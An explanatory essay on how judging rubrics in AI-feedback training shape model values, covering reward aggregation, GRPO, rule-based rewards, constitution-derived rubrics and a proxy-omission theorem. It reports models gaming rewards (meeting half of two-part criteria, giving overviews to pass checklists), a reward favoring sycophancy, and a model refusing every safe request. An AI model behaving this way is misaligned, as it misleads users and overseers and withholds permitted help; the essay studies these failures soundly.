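# How judging rubrics in AI feedback shape the values models learn

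## How a rubric becomes a training signal

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring a piece of work. Since about 2025, AI developers have used rubrics to train language models. One model writes answers, a judging model marks each answer against the rubric, and training makes the first model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The method suits tasks that software can't check. Software can confirm that a sum is correct or that code runs, but not that medical advice is sound or that a refusal is fair. A rubric breaks these qualities into items that the judging model can mark one by one.

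AI feedback is any training signal that comes from a model instead of from people. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that grades its outputs is called the judge. In self-reward, the most self-contained form of AI feedback, the policy or a copy of it is also the judge. Whoever writes the judge's rubric defines good behavior item by item. Only some of the values the writer cared about reach the finished model, and researchers disagree about which ones and why.

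### One prompt, from answers to update

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for the question of how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man with severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is too acidic) should get in the first four hours. He weighs 65 kg and has a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. The textbook formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq for full correction, but the reference answer is an initial dose of about 150 mEq, because correcting the whole deficit quickly is dangerous.

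In their experiments the policy, a model with seven billion parameters, writes sixteen answers to each prompt. The answers differ because a language model picks each next word partly at random. Take two short ones, invented for the purpose:

- Answer A: "Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours. This corrects only part of the deficit, because correcting all of it quickly could overshoot and harm him."
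- Answer B: "His deficit is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, so give 780 mEq over the first four hours."

The judge goes through the criteria and marks each as holding or not. Four of the original seven are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the bicarbonate requirement | 5 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | yes | no |
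| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | yes | no |
| Fault: does not mention the risk of rapid overcorrection | −1 | no | yes |

These marks have to become one number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard version of the formula. Write w for a criterion's weight, and let g be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Then the reward R is

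$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns the weight of each good property it has and each fault it avoids. Its score is the points earned divided by the total of all the weights, ignoring signs, so it falls between 0 and 1. Answer A earns 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 points out of 15, or 0.67. Answer B earns 5 out of 15, or 0.33. It recommends five times the prudent dose but still gets a third of the points, because its multiplication is correct and no criterion specifically penalizes an overdose.

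Summing separate marks in this way is additive aggregation. Gunjal and colleagues also used whole-response scoring, in which the judge sees the entire rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) includes a conjunctive version, in which a group of criteria earns credit only if all of them are met.

The last step turns rewards into changes in the policy. Most of this research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models after their initial pretraining, explains it as a comparison among several answers to one question. An older method, PPO, trains an extra model to predict what score to expect. GRPO drops that model and takes the average of the group as the expectation.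 Each answer gets an "advantage":

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r is an answer's reward, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the group has four members: A, B, a complete answer that scores 1, and a vague one ("ask a specialist") that scores 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.37. The complete answer has an advantage of +1.34, A has +0.45, B has −0.45 and the vague answer has −1.34. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the wording of the complete answer and A more probable, and the wording of B and the vague answer less probable. A cap limits how much any one update can change, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

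Three features of this procedure affect what a model learns. First, an answer is reinforced for being better than the rest of its group, even if it is bad. If answer B is grouped with three vague answers that each score 0, its advantage becomes +1.73, and training reinforces the overdose. Second, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every word of an answer. The judge marks each criterion separately, but the update doesn't track which sentence earned which mark, so it reinforces everything in an above-average answer equally, including habits of tone or length that no criterion covers. Third, a criterion that every answer in the group meets, or that none meets, adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out, so a criterion's influence on training can differ a good deal from its written weight.

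The exact form of the normalization, by contrast, matters little under GRPO. *RAR^2* (2026), which adapts rubric rewards to unreliable criteria, presents a version that subtracts points for faults and divides by the positive weights alone. Its stated purpose is to make rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weight. Under that version, A scores 9/14, B scores 4/14, and the vague answer scores slightly below zero. But for any one prompt, the two formulas differ only by a constant shift and a scale factor. GRPO removes both when it subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, so the advantages are identical. They would differ only if an implementation set negative totals to zero or used a variant of GRPO that skips the division.

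### From constitutions to prompt-specific rubrics

Developers trained models on other models' verdicts before they began using rubrics to produce those verdicts. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which Lambert describes as the work that started the field of AI feedback. It uses a written set of principles, the constitution, in two ways. First, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers against one principle after another, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. Then a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and those choices replace human preference labels in the usual training process.

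The approach spread in large part because it is cheap. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, and one from a strong model less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says, human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. This difference matters a great deal for the values a model learns, because random errors tend to cancel over thousands of comparisons and a consistent bias does not.

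Self-rewarding language models followed in 2024, when Yuan and colleagues had a model supply its own feedback and get better at doing so over successive rounds. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces later work on self-evolving rubrics back to this method. Also around 2024, developers were getting large gains in mathematics and coding by rewarding answers that a program could verify. Lambert presents rubrics as an attempt to extend that success to questions without checkable answers. Gunjal and colleagues describe a verifiable reward as a rubric with a single criterion, "matches the correct answer", which has a weight of 1. Their method generalizes this to many criteria with different weights.

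The main change between 2022 and 2025 was in how detailed the criteria were. Shan and Shao treat a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object. The constitution holds criteria set before anyone has seen the prompt, and a rubric makes those criteria specific once the prompt is known. For the man with acidosis, the general principle "avoid harm" becomes "about 150 mEq over the first four hours". A judge can mark the specific criterion far more consistently, but it doesn't carry over to the next patient.

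### Who uses rubric rewards, and who writes them

Two laboratories described the practice in technical reports in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models, which learn from many human labels to output only a score. For tasks that are hard to verify, the company now collects training data with rubrics and uses the policy itself as the judge, training it to judge and answer at the same time. DeepSeek reports that this requires only a small set of human annotations. The rubrics affect the final model indirectly, because DeepSeek first trains specialist models with reinforcement learning and then trains the final model to imitate more than ten of them.

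Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used a "self-critique rubric reward" for open-ended writing in Kimi K2. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes extending rubric judging to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents and other artifacts, where it supplements rewards from automatic checks. The report describes the graders as "aligned with Kimi's values" and gives as examples helpfulness, readiness of response, relevance to context, a suitable level of detail, the appearance of the output, and strict instruction following. These all concern the user's experience of a product. The examples do not include honesty or avoiding harm, though Moonshot does not present the list as complete. The company also rotates several rubrics for different contexts to limit reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score without achieving what the score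 is meant to measure.

Rubric scoring is a regular part of training for at least two large families of models, for both chat and agents. It is harder to tell what other leading developers do. Lambert calls industry's best practices "more opaque" than the research literature. He reports that Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models, but that does not show how much of their training uses itemized criteria.

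Experts write some rubrics. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on prompts that carried an average of 7.4 criteria curated by experts, with a Google model as judge. Fifty training steps cost about 12 dollars in judging fees. Experts' time is scarcer, so most training rubrics come from models. *RubricHub* (2026) generates them in bulk, using ordinary software to check countable requirements such as word limits and a judge to assess qualities such as depth of reasoning or tone. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs the rubric-writing model to make each criterion separately judgeable, avoid overlap, and choose criteria that a response cannot easily satisfy with templates, stuffed keywords or sheer length. QA-LIGN (Dineen and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a constitution, breaks its fixed principles into questions about each response,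 and builds the reward from the answers.

Gunjal and colleagues tested how much it matters who writes the rubric. They trained the same policy on different rubrics and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The policy scored 34.8 percent when trained with rubrics written by humans, 35.9 percent with rubrics from a model that had seen a good reference answer, and 32.0 percent with rubrics from a model that had not. Experts seem to contribute more by knowing the right answer than by phrasing the criteria. Still, the gaps are small, and a score on medical criteria cannot show whether humans and models leave different things out of their rubrics.

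### From scoring guide to specification

A teacher who knows what a good essay looks like can make up for a flawed rubric, noticing plagiarism even if the rubric omits it and working out what a badly worded item means. A reward formula counts only the listed items, as worded. For example, one item in the science rubric printed by Gunjal and colleagues penalizes a common error with a weight of −1, but its text reads "The answer must not incorrectly assume" and then names the error. A human marker would understand the intent, but the formula, if applied literally, would take a point from every answer that *avoids* the error. In training, the team avoided this problem by wording such items positively and giving them a positive weight of 0.9.

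A rubric has more influence in training than in a classroom, where thirty pupils hand in thirty essays and learn a little from the marks. One pass over the medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues, with about 20,000 prompts and sixteen answers to each, yields some 320,000 scored answers, and each group of answers moves the policy toward whatever scored higher. If the judge sticks to the rubric, two answers that differ only in ways it doesn't cover receive the same reward, so when no criterion concerns honesty, an answer gets no extra reward just for being more honest. Any honesty the policy keeps comes from its earlier training, from the penalty on drift, or from honest answers happening to score well on the listed criteria.

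A scoring guide becomes a specification because it determines what training pushes toward, including things its writers never thought about. Mahmoud and colleagues call rubric rewards "proxy objectives" because training teaches the policy to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, and the rubric only approximates what its writers wanted. Shan and Shao add that a rubric is also a prompt to the judge, so its wording, its layout and the format it asks for can all shift the scores. Under self-reward, the model in training is also the judge, and the text of the rubric is one of the few things that stay fixed.

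### Two ways for a score to go wrong

Educational testing researchers have had terms for these problems for decades. They call the quality an assessor wants to measure, such as good writing or good medical advice, the construct. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argues that a test score is never the same thing as its construct, only one of many possible indicators of it. He identifies two main threats to the link between score and construct, and argues that both are present in every assessment.

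Construct underrepresentation means that an assessment leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. In Messick's example, American standards for school mathematics define "mathematical power" to include skill in communicating mathematical ideas. A test that scored only calculation would miss that skill, and pupils preparing for it would have no reason to practice explaining. Mahmoud and colleagues found what looks like the same problem in AI feedback. They trained a policy on medical and scientific rubrics with a fairly accurate judge. Strong judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges who did not see it preferred the model from before training. The trained model improved on completeness and on criteria that ask for some content to be present, but it declined in factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. The team points out that the evidence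 that the rubrics' contents caused the decline is correlational. But all the weights in its data were positive, so the part of the formula that rewards avoiding faults was never used.

Construct-irrelevant variance, the opposite threat, is variation in scores caused by something outside the construct. Pupils who know the history but read poorly lose marks on a history test written in difficult prose. Irrelevant factors can also make a test too easy for some pupils, such as those who already know the passage in a reading test. In AI feedback, the judge is a common source of this variance. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected it. In about a third of these cases, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted one. A policy can raise its score with such a judge by meeting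 only half of each two-part criterion.

Messick's definition refers to *reliable* variance, and that qualifier matters more in training than in a classroom. A judge's random errors push the policy in no particular direction and largely cancel out, but a judge that is lenient in the same way every time pushes the policy in the same direction with every batch.

Messick also warns that what counts as irrelevant is contentious. Communication skill, for example, contaminates scores on a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of what a test of mathematical power is meant to measure. Much of the argument over rubrics is likewise about what they should measure. A longer answer to a medical question might be better advice or might be padding, and nobody can tell which from the scores until someone has specified what "good medical advice" includes.

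### What would show that a model holds a value

A language model's value can be defined behaviorally as a consideration the model gives weight to across situations, as measured on cases and criteria not used in its training. This definition leaves open whether the model cares about anything. It rules out a rising training score as evidence, though that is the easiest evidence to get, because the model can raise its score by learning the specific items in the rubric or the specific weaknesses of the judge.

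Two of the kinds of evidence that Messick asks of any test also apply directly to a policy trained on a rubric. The first is whether the result generalizes to other tasks, occasions and raters. A policy that learned caution from the bicarbonate rubric should also be cautious about an insulin dose when no criterion mentions caution, and should remain so when the user is impatient and wants the whole correction now. If caution always gives way to other considerations, the policy gives it no real weight. The second is how the result relates to other measures. Caution should show up in several independent tests of caution, and it should be distinguishable from traits that often accompany it. If the policy has become vaguer about everything, including harmless questions, or if its answers have just grown long enough to contain a warning somewhere, it has learned something other than caution.

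Most experiments change either the criteria or the judge between training and testing, but not both. Gunjal and colleagues trained on criteria written by models and tested on criteria from physicians, but used the same judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, for both. Mahmoud and colleagues later chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge in their study because it agreed with their panel on only 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones. Their main comparison used new judges but kept the kind of rubric the policy had trained on. Evidence that a model has learned a value requires changing both, because otherwise the gain could be confined to the listed criteria or depend on the original judge's leniency.

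## The case that written criteria protect values

Some researchers who build rubric rewards argue that a value is safest in training when someone has written it down. They compare rubrics with an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people pick the better of two answers to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their picks, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. Each label records which answer won but not why. An answer that won because it was honest gets the same label as one that won because it flattered the reader, so the reward model may learn to favor either quality.

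Developers and critics can read a written criterion, object to it, and propose rewording it or giving it more weight. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) argue that written criteria separate what judges prefer from what developers intend a model to optimize. Dineen and colleagues built QA-LIGN to address a similar problem, arguing that a single reward number obscures which objectives drive training. Teachers defend classroom rubrics in much the same way, and there is some evidence that seeing the criteria helps students.

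The argument makes two claims. The claim about quality is that models trained on written criteria turn out better. The claim about control is that editing one criterion changes the trained model in that respect and not much else. Protecting values depends mostly on control, but until 2026 most of the evidence was about quality.

### What preference labels hide

OpenAI ran into the problem while training models on human safety labels. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that some annotators, when ranking answers to messages about self-harm, favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which does not help users in other countries. A more serious fault appeared only after a full training run, when the model refused every safe request in the test set. The reward model needed low-rated examples of such refusals to learn that they are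 bad, but only a third of the safe prompts had one. As a result, refusals were rated good three times as often as bad across the data. No single label was wrong, and the safety labels made up only 1 percent of the reward model's data.

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), another OpenAI team, looked for such lessons inside finished reward models. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, they trained a language model to write rubrics, rewarding it when a judge using the rubric agreed with an existing reward model. The highest-scoring rubrics describe in readable terms what the reward model favors. One reward model was trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. Its rubric ranked concrete deliverables above accuracy and included a preference for confident answers that accept the user's premise. Another reward model, for web pages, gave a higher score to a page with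 a better layout even though its buttons were broken.

These descriptions are approximate. The rubrics matched the ordinary users' reward model on about 76 percent of held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50. The team also wrote in March 2026 that it was still unclear whether editing a criterion would reliably change a model trained on the edited rubric.

### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues had already replaced part of the human labeling with written rules. OpenAI has used the method since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The rules are built from short true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental toward the user". The best combination depends on the request. Someone who asks for help with a crime should get a brief refusal without a lecture, someone who describes wanting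 to harm themselves should get an empathetic refusal, and someone who asks a safe question should get an answer.

A grading model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here the first term is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the team generated four answers of known rank for each prompt, for example a perfect refusal, two clumsy refusals and an answer with forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights until the total reward put the answers in the right order. This takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights. The only human labels were for 518 answers, and the researchers used these labels to refine the grader's instructions.

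Members of the team then compared models without knowing which was which. A model trained only for helpfulness was safe 93.6 percent of the time and answered 98.1 percent of safe requests. The model trained on rules was safe 97.3 percent of the time and answered 97.0 percent of safe requests. The model trained on human safety labels (after the researchers had repaired the imbalance) produced no unsafe answers, but it answered only 84.7 percent of safe requests. Compared with training only for helpfulness, the rules therefore improved safety by nearly four points and reduced answers to safe requests by about one point, a much smaller reduction than human labels caused.

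This was a favorable case for written criteria, since it is easy to check whether an answer contains an apology. Even so, only the largest grader Mu and colleagues used judged 94 percent of the statements correctly, and the smallest got 44 percent right. They warned that rules would be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, and OpenAI added that moving safety checks from people to models can reduce human oversight.

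### Do criteria make better models?

In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric rewards on the harder tasks, comparing them with having the same judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric version scored up to 31 percent higher in relative terms on HealthBench, and 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The smaller gain is in one way more informative, because a multiple-choice answer is right or wrong whatever a judge thinks of it, so the gain can't have come from the model learning to please judges.

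The rubrics seem to have helped beyond the effect of the expert-level reference answer shown to the model that wrote them. In the team's 1,000-prompt HealthBench test, training on plain ratings gave a score of 23.9 percent. Letting the judge compare each answer with the reference raised the score to 31.7, and using rubrics written without the reference raised it to 32.0. Breaking quality into items therefore helped about as much as giving the judge a good answer, and combining the two by writing rubrics from the reference helped more (35.9). Four generic criteria applied to every question, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than prompt-specific ones.

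The results give less support to the claim about control. Whole-response scoring with the rubric in view did better overall than additive aggregation, which the team found could be brittle with fixed weights. But in whole-response scoring the weights are only labels, such as "Essential" or "Optional", that the judge reads before rating, so a developer can see the criteria and still not know how much each one counted. Removing the labels raised the score slightly, from 37.2 to 38.8 percent, and removing the criteria about faults made no difference. In these experiments the criteria seem to have helped mostly by showing the judge what to look for.

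In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on everyday requests, using 130,000 instructions from real conversations. Small models answered them with varying success, and a larger model turned the ways an answer could fail into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, each rated for importance from 0 to 100. A 72-billion-parameter judge model scored two answers per instruction on every item, with help from short programs where software could check the requirement. The researchers then trained the policy on the pairs that differed most, using direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

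In the table below, the first three benchmarks test whether a model meets explicit constraints, and the last two are win rates against a GPT-4 model on general requests.

| Training signal | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork, a leading reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
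| The same judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The last two rows give the most telling comparison. The policy got slightly or clearly worse on all five measures when the 72-billion-parameter judge had no checklist, and improved on all five when the judge had one, though by only a tenth of a point on strict IFEval. The Skywork reward model did far better on AlpacaEval and also raised the InFoBench score, but it made the policy worse on strict IFEval and FollowBench. On FollowBench, the checklist produced its largest gains on qualifiers that narrow what a good answer may contain. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that itemized feedback teaches a model to attend to the entire instruction.

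A model can attend to the instruction without protecting values. When the team used checklists to pick the better of two answers on RewardBench, a test of reward models, they chose correctly on 71.4 percent of the safety cases, compared with 93.0 percent for Skywork. The team says the method is no substitute for safety training. The checklists probably scored lower because they are drawn from the instruction, and a person who asks for something harmful doesn't also ask to be refused, so the list has no item for refusal.

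An early failure in the same project shows how written criteria can be repaired. Some models learned to satisfy the checklist by giving an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist, at full weight, that the response address the request directly and in a tone that suited the context. This item combines two demands, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often credit such criteria when only half is met. Still, the team could see what was missing and add it. With a conventional reward model, they would have had to collect new comparisons and hope that the model learned the requirement from them.

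### A constitution in 329 items

Gaebler and colleagues ran the experiment that Sodhi and colleagues had called for, using a much larger rubric. They started from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, a long document that covers topics including helpfulness, honesty, avoiding harm and human oversight. Claude Opus 4.7 divided the text among several copies of itself, and each copy turned the behaviors in its part into rubric items. Each item has a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale with a description of each level, and notes for the judge. One item scores, from 0 to 2, how far a response moves toward crossing an absolute prohibition because of a clever argument. A response that only suggests a better argument could override the principle scores 1.

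The team set four requirements for the rubric, all meant to make it safe to change a weight:

- Coverage: the rubric should include a broad range of behaviors, since changing one weight could shift unlisted behavior in ways nobody controls.
- Coherence: each item should capture a single behavior. The team split an item on political balance into separate items for liberal and conservative argument, so that a response that argues both sides well looks different from one that argues neither.
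- Monotonicity: a higher score should always mean more of the same thing. Feedback can be too harsh or too soft, so these became two items.
- Judgeability: a judge should be able to score the item consistently from what it can see, including when the behavior has no occasion to arise.

The result was 329 items, about 60 percent of them on being helpful and avoiding harm. Most of them rarely distinguished one answer from another in the planned experiments. The team kept the items whose scores varied at least as much as those of a yes-or-no item that applies 10 percent of the time, along with any they intended to adjust, which left 89.

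The weights came from the models themselves. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each scored a set of candidate answers on the 89 items. Each then read the full constitution and ranked the same candidates by picking the best, setting it aside and picking again. If φ(x, y) is the list of scores for answer y to prompt x, and β is the list of weights, the reward is the weighted sum β·φ(x, y). The team assumed that the model picks answer y from the remaining set S with probability

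$$P(y\mid S)=\frac{e^{\beta\cdot\phi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'\in S}e^{\beta\cdot\phi(x,y')}}$$

and chose the weights that made the observed rankings most likely. Each model was later trained on the reward built from its own scores and rankings, which makes this a form of self-reward. The fitted weights show how the model traded one consideration against another when it tried to apply the constitution.

### Changing the weights

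To test control, Gaebler and colleagues changed only a few weights. For each training prompt, they picked the candidate with the highest reward under the new weights and trained the model to imitate it. The prompts and candidates stayed the same, so any difference between the trained models came from the weights.

For politics they wrote r₀ for the original reward, g for an item's score and σ for the standard deviation of the original reward, and used

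$$r'=r_0+\frac{\beta_{\text{lean}}}{2}\,\sigma\,(g_{\text{conservative}}-g_{\text{liberal}})$$

Raising β_lean rewards conservative argument and penalizes liberal argument by the same amount. The trained models answered questions such as what they thought of stricter gun control, and a separate OpenAI model judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each answer better. All three models moved in the intended direction. Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the range the team measured across other companies' models.

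The models' political lean also shifted on seven groups of topics that the team had kept out of training, including abortion, guns and climate. The evaluation used a different judge model, which scored how audiences would receive an answer, whereas the training items scored how fully the answer developed each side's arguments. Few rubric experiments change both the judge and the criterion. Political lean may not be a value that anyone wants to protect, but the result is good evidence that the effects of changing one written criterion can spread beyond the cases used to teach it.

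The second test used harmful requests. The team raised the weight on four items about helpfulness, such as engaging with the user's final goals and treating the user as an intelligent adult. The models became more helpful and also more harmful, including on categories of request held back from training. The weights on the harm items had not changed, but they now counted for less relative to the helpfulness items. A developer who wants to protect a value therefore has to watch the weights on other items as well as the weights on the items that protect it.

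Side effects were modest. Changing the political weight had little effect on harmfulness. Raising the helpfulness weight made some models' answers more liberal, most clearly in the versions of Gemma that the team had pushed hardest toward conservative positions. General knowledge scores stayed fairly stable. Qwen and GPT-OSS mostly scored lower on instruction following than before fine-tuning, at every setting, which suggests that the drop came from the fine-tuning itself rather than the particular weights.

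The team points out that selecting from fixed candidates applies less optimization pressure than the reinforcement learning that developers normally use. For each harmful request, the pool held two answers from an existing data set, a softened rewrite and a refusal. The reward could favor a bad answer among those four, but it couldn't lead the policy to an unforeseen answer outside the pool. Under GRPO, the policy writes new answers in every round, so it can find answers that the judge overrates. Whether the controls still work under that pressure is an open question, and other experiments have found losses under it.

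### Finding sycophancy in the weights

Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, is hard to judge with any rubric. The team's first version of the item checked for signs such as praise. But a good poem deserves praise, and a model penalized for giving it might become grudging but no more independent. An answer is sycophantic if the model would have judged differently had the user wanted something else, and no one can tell that from the answer alone.

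Gaebler and colleagues therefore scored it by a counterfactual comparison. Suppose a user writes "I really like this poem" and asks for feedback, and the model rates the poem 4 out of 5. The judge rewrites the request to remove any hint of the user's opinion, keeping the poem the same. A fresh copy of the model answers this neutral version and rates the poem 3. The judge then reports which way the original answer moved relative to the fresh one, and how far, on a scale from 0 to 4. Here the rating moved toward what the user wanted, and the shift scores a 2. Differences in warmth, wording or length don't count.

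The rubric classifies a shift toward the user's wishes as sycophancy and a shift away from them as "performative independence", which covers models that disagree in order to look unbiased. Without the second item, a penalty on sycophancy could teach a model to be contrary.

Gemma's fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, meaning that its reward favored sycophantic answers. Qwen's was close to zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. Gemma's weight was positive even though the model was given the full text of Anthropic's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, when it ranked the answers. A developer who trained on Gemma's rankings through an ordinary reward model would have passed the preference on without knowing it.

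One weight among 89 should be interpreted cautiously. It describes how Gemma ranked answers that were equal on the other 88 items, and the team estimated all the weights from about 800 rankings. Some items surely overlap, and in this kind of model they can raise or lower one another's weights. But the finding fits earlier research in which preference-based rewards favored sycophancy, and the correction worked when the team tried it.

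They subtracted a penalty for both items, sycophancy and performative independence, and trained the models on the new selections. They measured the effect without a judge by asking each trained model to rate the same piece of writing twice, once for a user who liked it and once for a user who didn't, and taking the difference between the ratings. As the penalty rose, the difference shrank substantially in all three models. At the stronger penalty settings, it was smaller than in any of the other companies' models the team tested. The training examples were poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement carried over to arguments, which were not in the training examples. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because scoring errors sometimes let a more sycophantic answer through.

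This is the strongest result for the view that written criteria protect values. But the rubric alone did not protect independence of judgment. The reward as first fitted would have trained Gemma to be *more* sycophantic, so someone had to read the weights, notice that one had the wrong sign and overrule it. The team also tried an automatic safeguard that kept the weight of every desirable behavior at zero or above and that of every undesirable one at zero or below. The rankings could then determine how much each item mattered but could not make the reward favor an undesirable behavior. Results with this version were similar.

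### Keeping a bias out

The rubric gave a different kind of protection in an experiment on gender. The models read a description of a person and recommended either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. Only the name and pronouns varied, so a model that ignored them would match the stereotype half the time.

Gaebler and colleagues then corrupted the preference labels by reversing those that favored the recommendation that went against the stereotype. They varied the probability of reversal from 0 to 1 across experiments. Policies trained through five conventional reward models learned the bias, and it grew stronger as the corruption increased. The bias also appeared when these policies recommended films, a task they had never trained on. Policies trained through the rubric changed little.

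The explanation is that the rubric's discrimination item measures how much answers differ by identity, not whom the difference favors. As with sycophancy, the judge uses a counterfactual: it removes the signs of identity, gets a fresh answer and scores how far the two differ. A weight on the item can punish unequal treatment or, if the labels are bad enough, reward it, but it cannot specifically reward sending women to one job and men to another. That bias could get in only through other items that happened to correlate with it.

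The comparison was somewhat uneven. The conventional reward models trained solely on 400 hiring labels, while the rubric's weights came from 200 of those labels and 600 uncorrupted rankings from the other experiments. Part of the rubric's resistance may come from this dilution of the hiring labels.

The same narrowness would also exclude a good consideration that the rubric had no item for. The team acknowledges that any behavior missing from the rubric stays outside direct control, and that training pressure may shift to it. They changed the weights of only a few of the 89 items, so most of the constitution remains untested in this way. Some behaviors never became items, including deliberate underperformance, which the team left out because no judge can detect it from a single answer without knowing what the model can do.

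## The case that what a rubric omits is lost

Gaebler and colleagues acknowledged that even their rubric of 329 items leaves things out. Some researchers argue that training erodes the qualities a rubric omits, because a model that gives them up can more easily score well on the listed ones.

The argument begins with the limit on how much a model can write and a reader can take in. A sentence that adds one more symptom to a list takes room from explaining the main one. Training rewards only the qualities the rubric lists. Among answers of similar skill, those that give the most room to these qualities score highest, so GRPO makes answers like them more likely. The next group of answers comes from the updated policy, so training can keep replacing unlisted qualities with listed ones as long as any unlisted ones remain. This can happen even if nobody dislikes the omitted qualities and the policy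 has no information about the rubric.

The idea comes from economics. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their effort among several tasks, some of them hard to measure. Their example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills to teach the narrow basics that standardized tests cover.

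### The omission theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the argument into a theorem. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a state s gives the level of each. The person's utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. A machine changes the state to maximize a proxy, a stand-in for utility that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The main assumptions are:

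- Scarcity: a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that increases with every attribute. Every attribute therefore uses up some of a shared resource.
- Floors: each attribute i has a minimum level, bᵢ.
- A sensible proxy: the proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes.
- Complete optimization: the machine continues until it has pushed the proxy as high as the feasible states allow.

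According to the theorem, if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute ended above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free some of the shared resource, which the machine could use to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then be higher than in the supposed final state, so that state could not have been final.

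Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not be bad, since a floor can be tolerable. They also prove that maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states that give the person at least u is compact (closed and bounded). The second is that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Roughly, compactness means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Without compactness, unlimited harm is no longer guaranteed for every incomplete proxy.

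Suppose a policy has nine units of effort to divide among covering relevant facts (a), explaining them (b) and checking that they are true (c). The answer's true value is √a + √b + √c, so effort on each has diminishing returns, but the rubric scores only √a + √b.

| a | b | c | Rubric score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.74 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
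| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The rubric score rises steadily from 3.46 to 4.24, while the true value falls from 5.20 to 4.24. Most of that fall comes late. Taking the first unit of effort away from checking lowers the true value by 0.04, and taking the last lowers it by 0.76. A developer who inspected the answers early in training would find almost nothing wrong.

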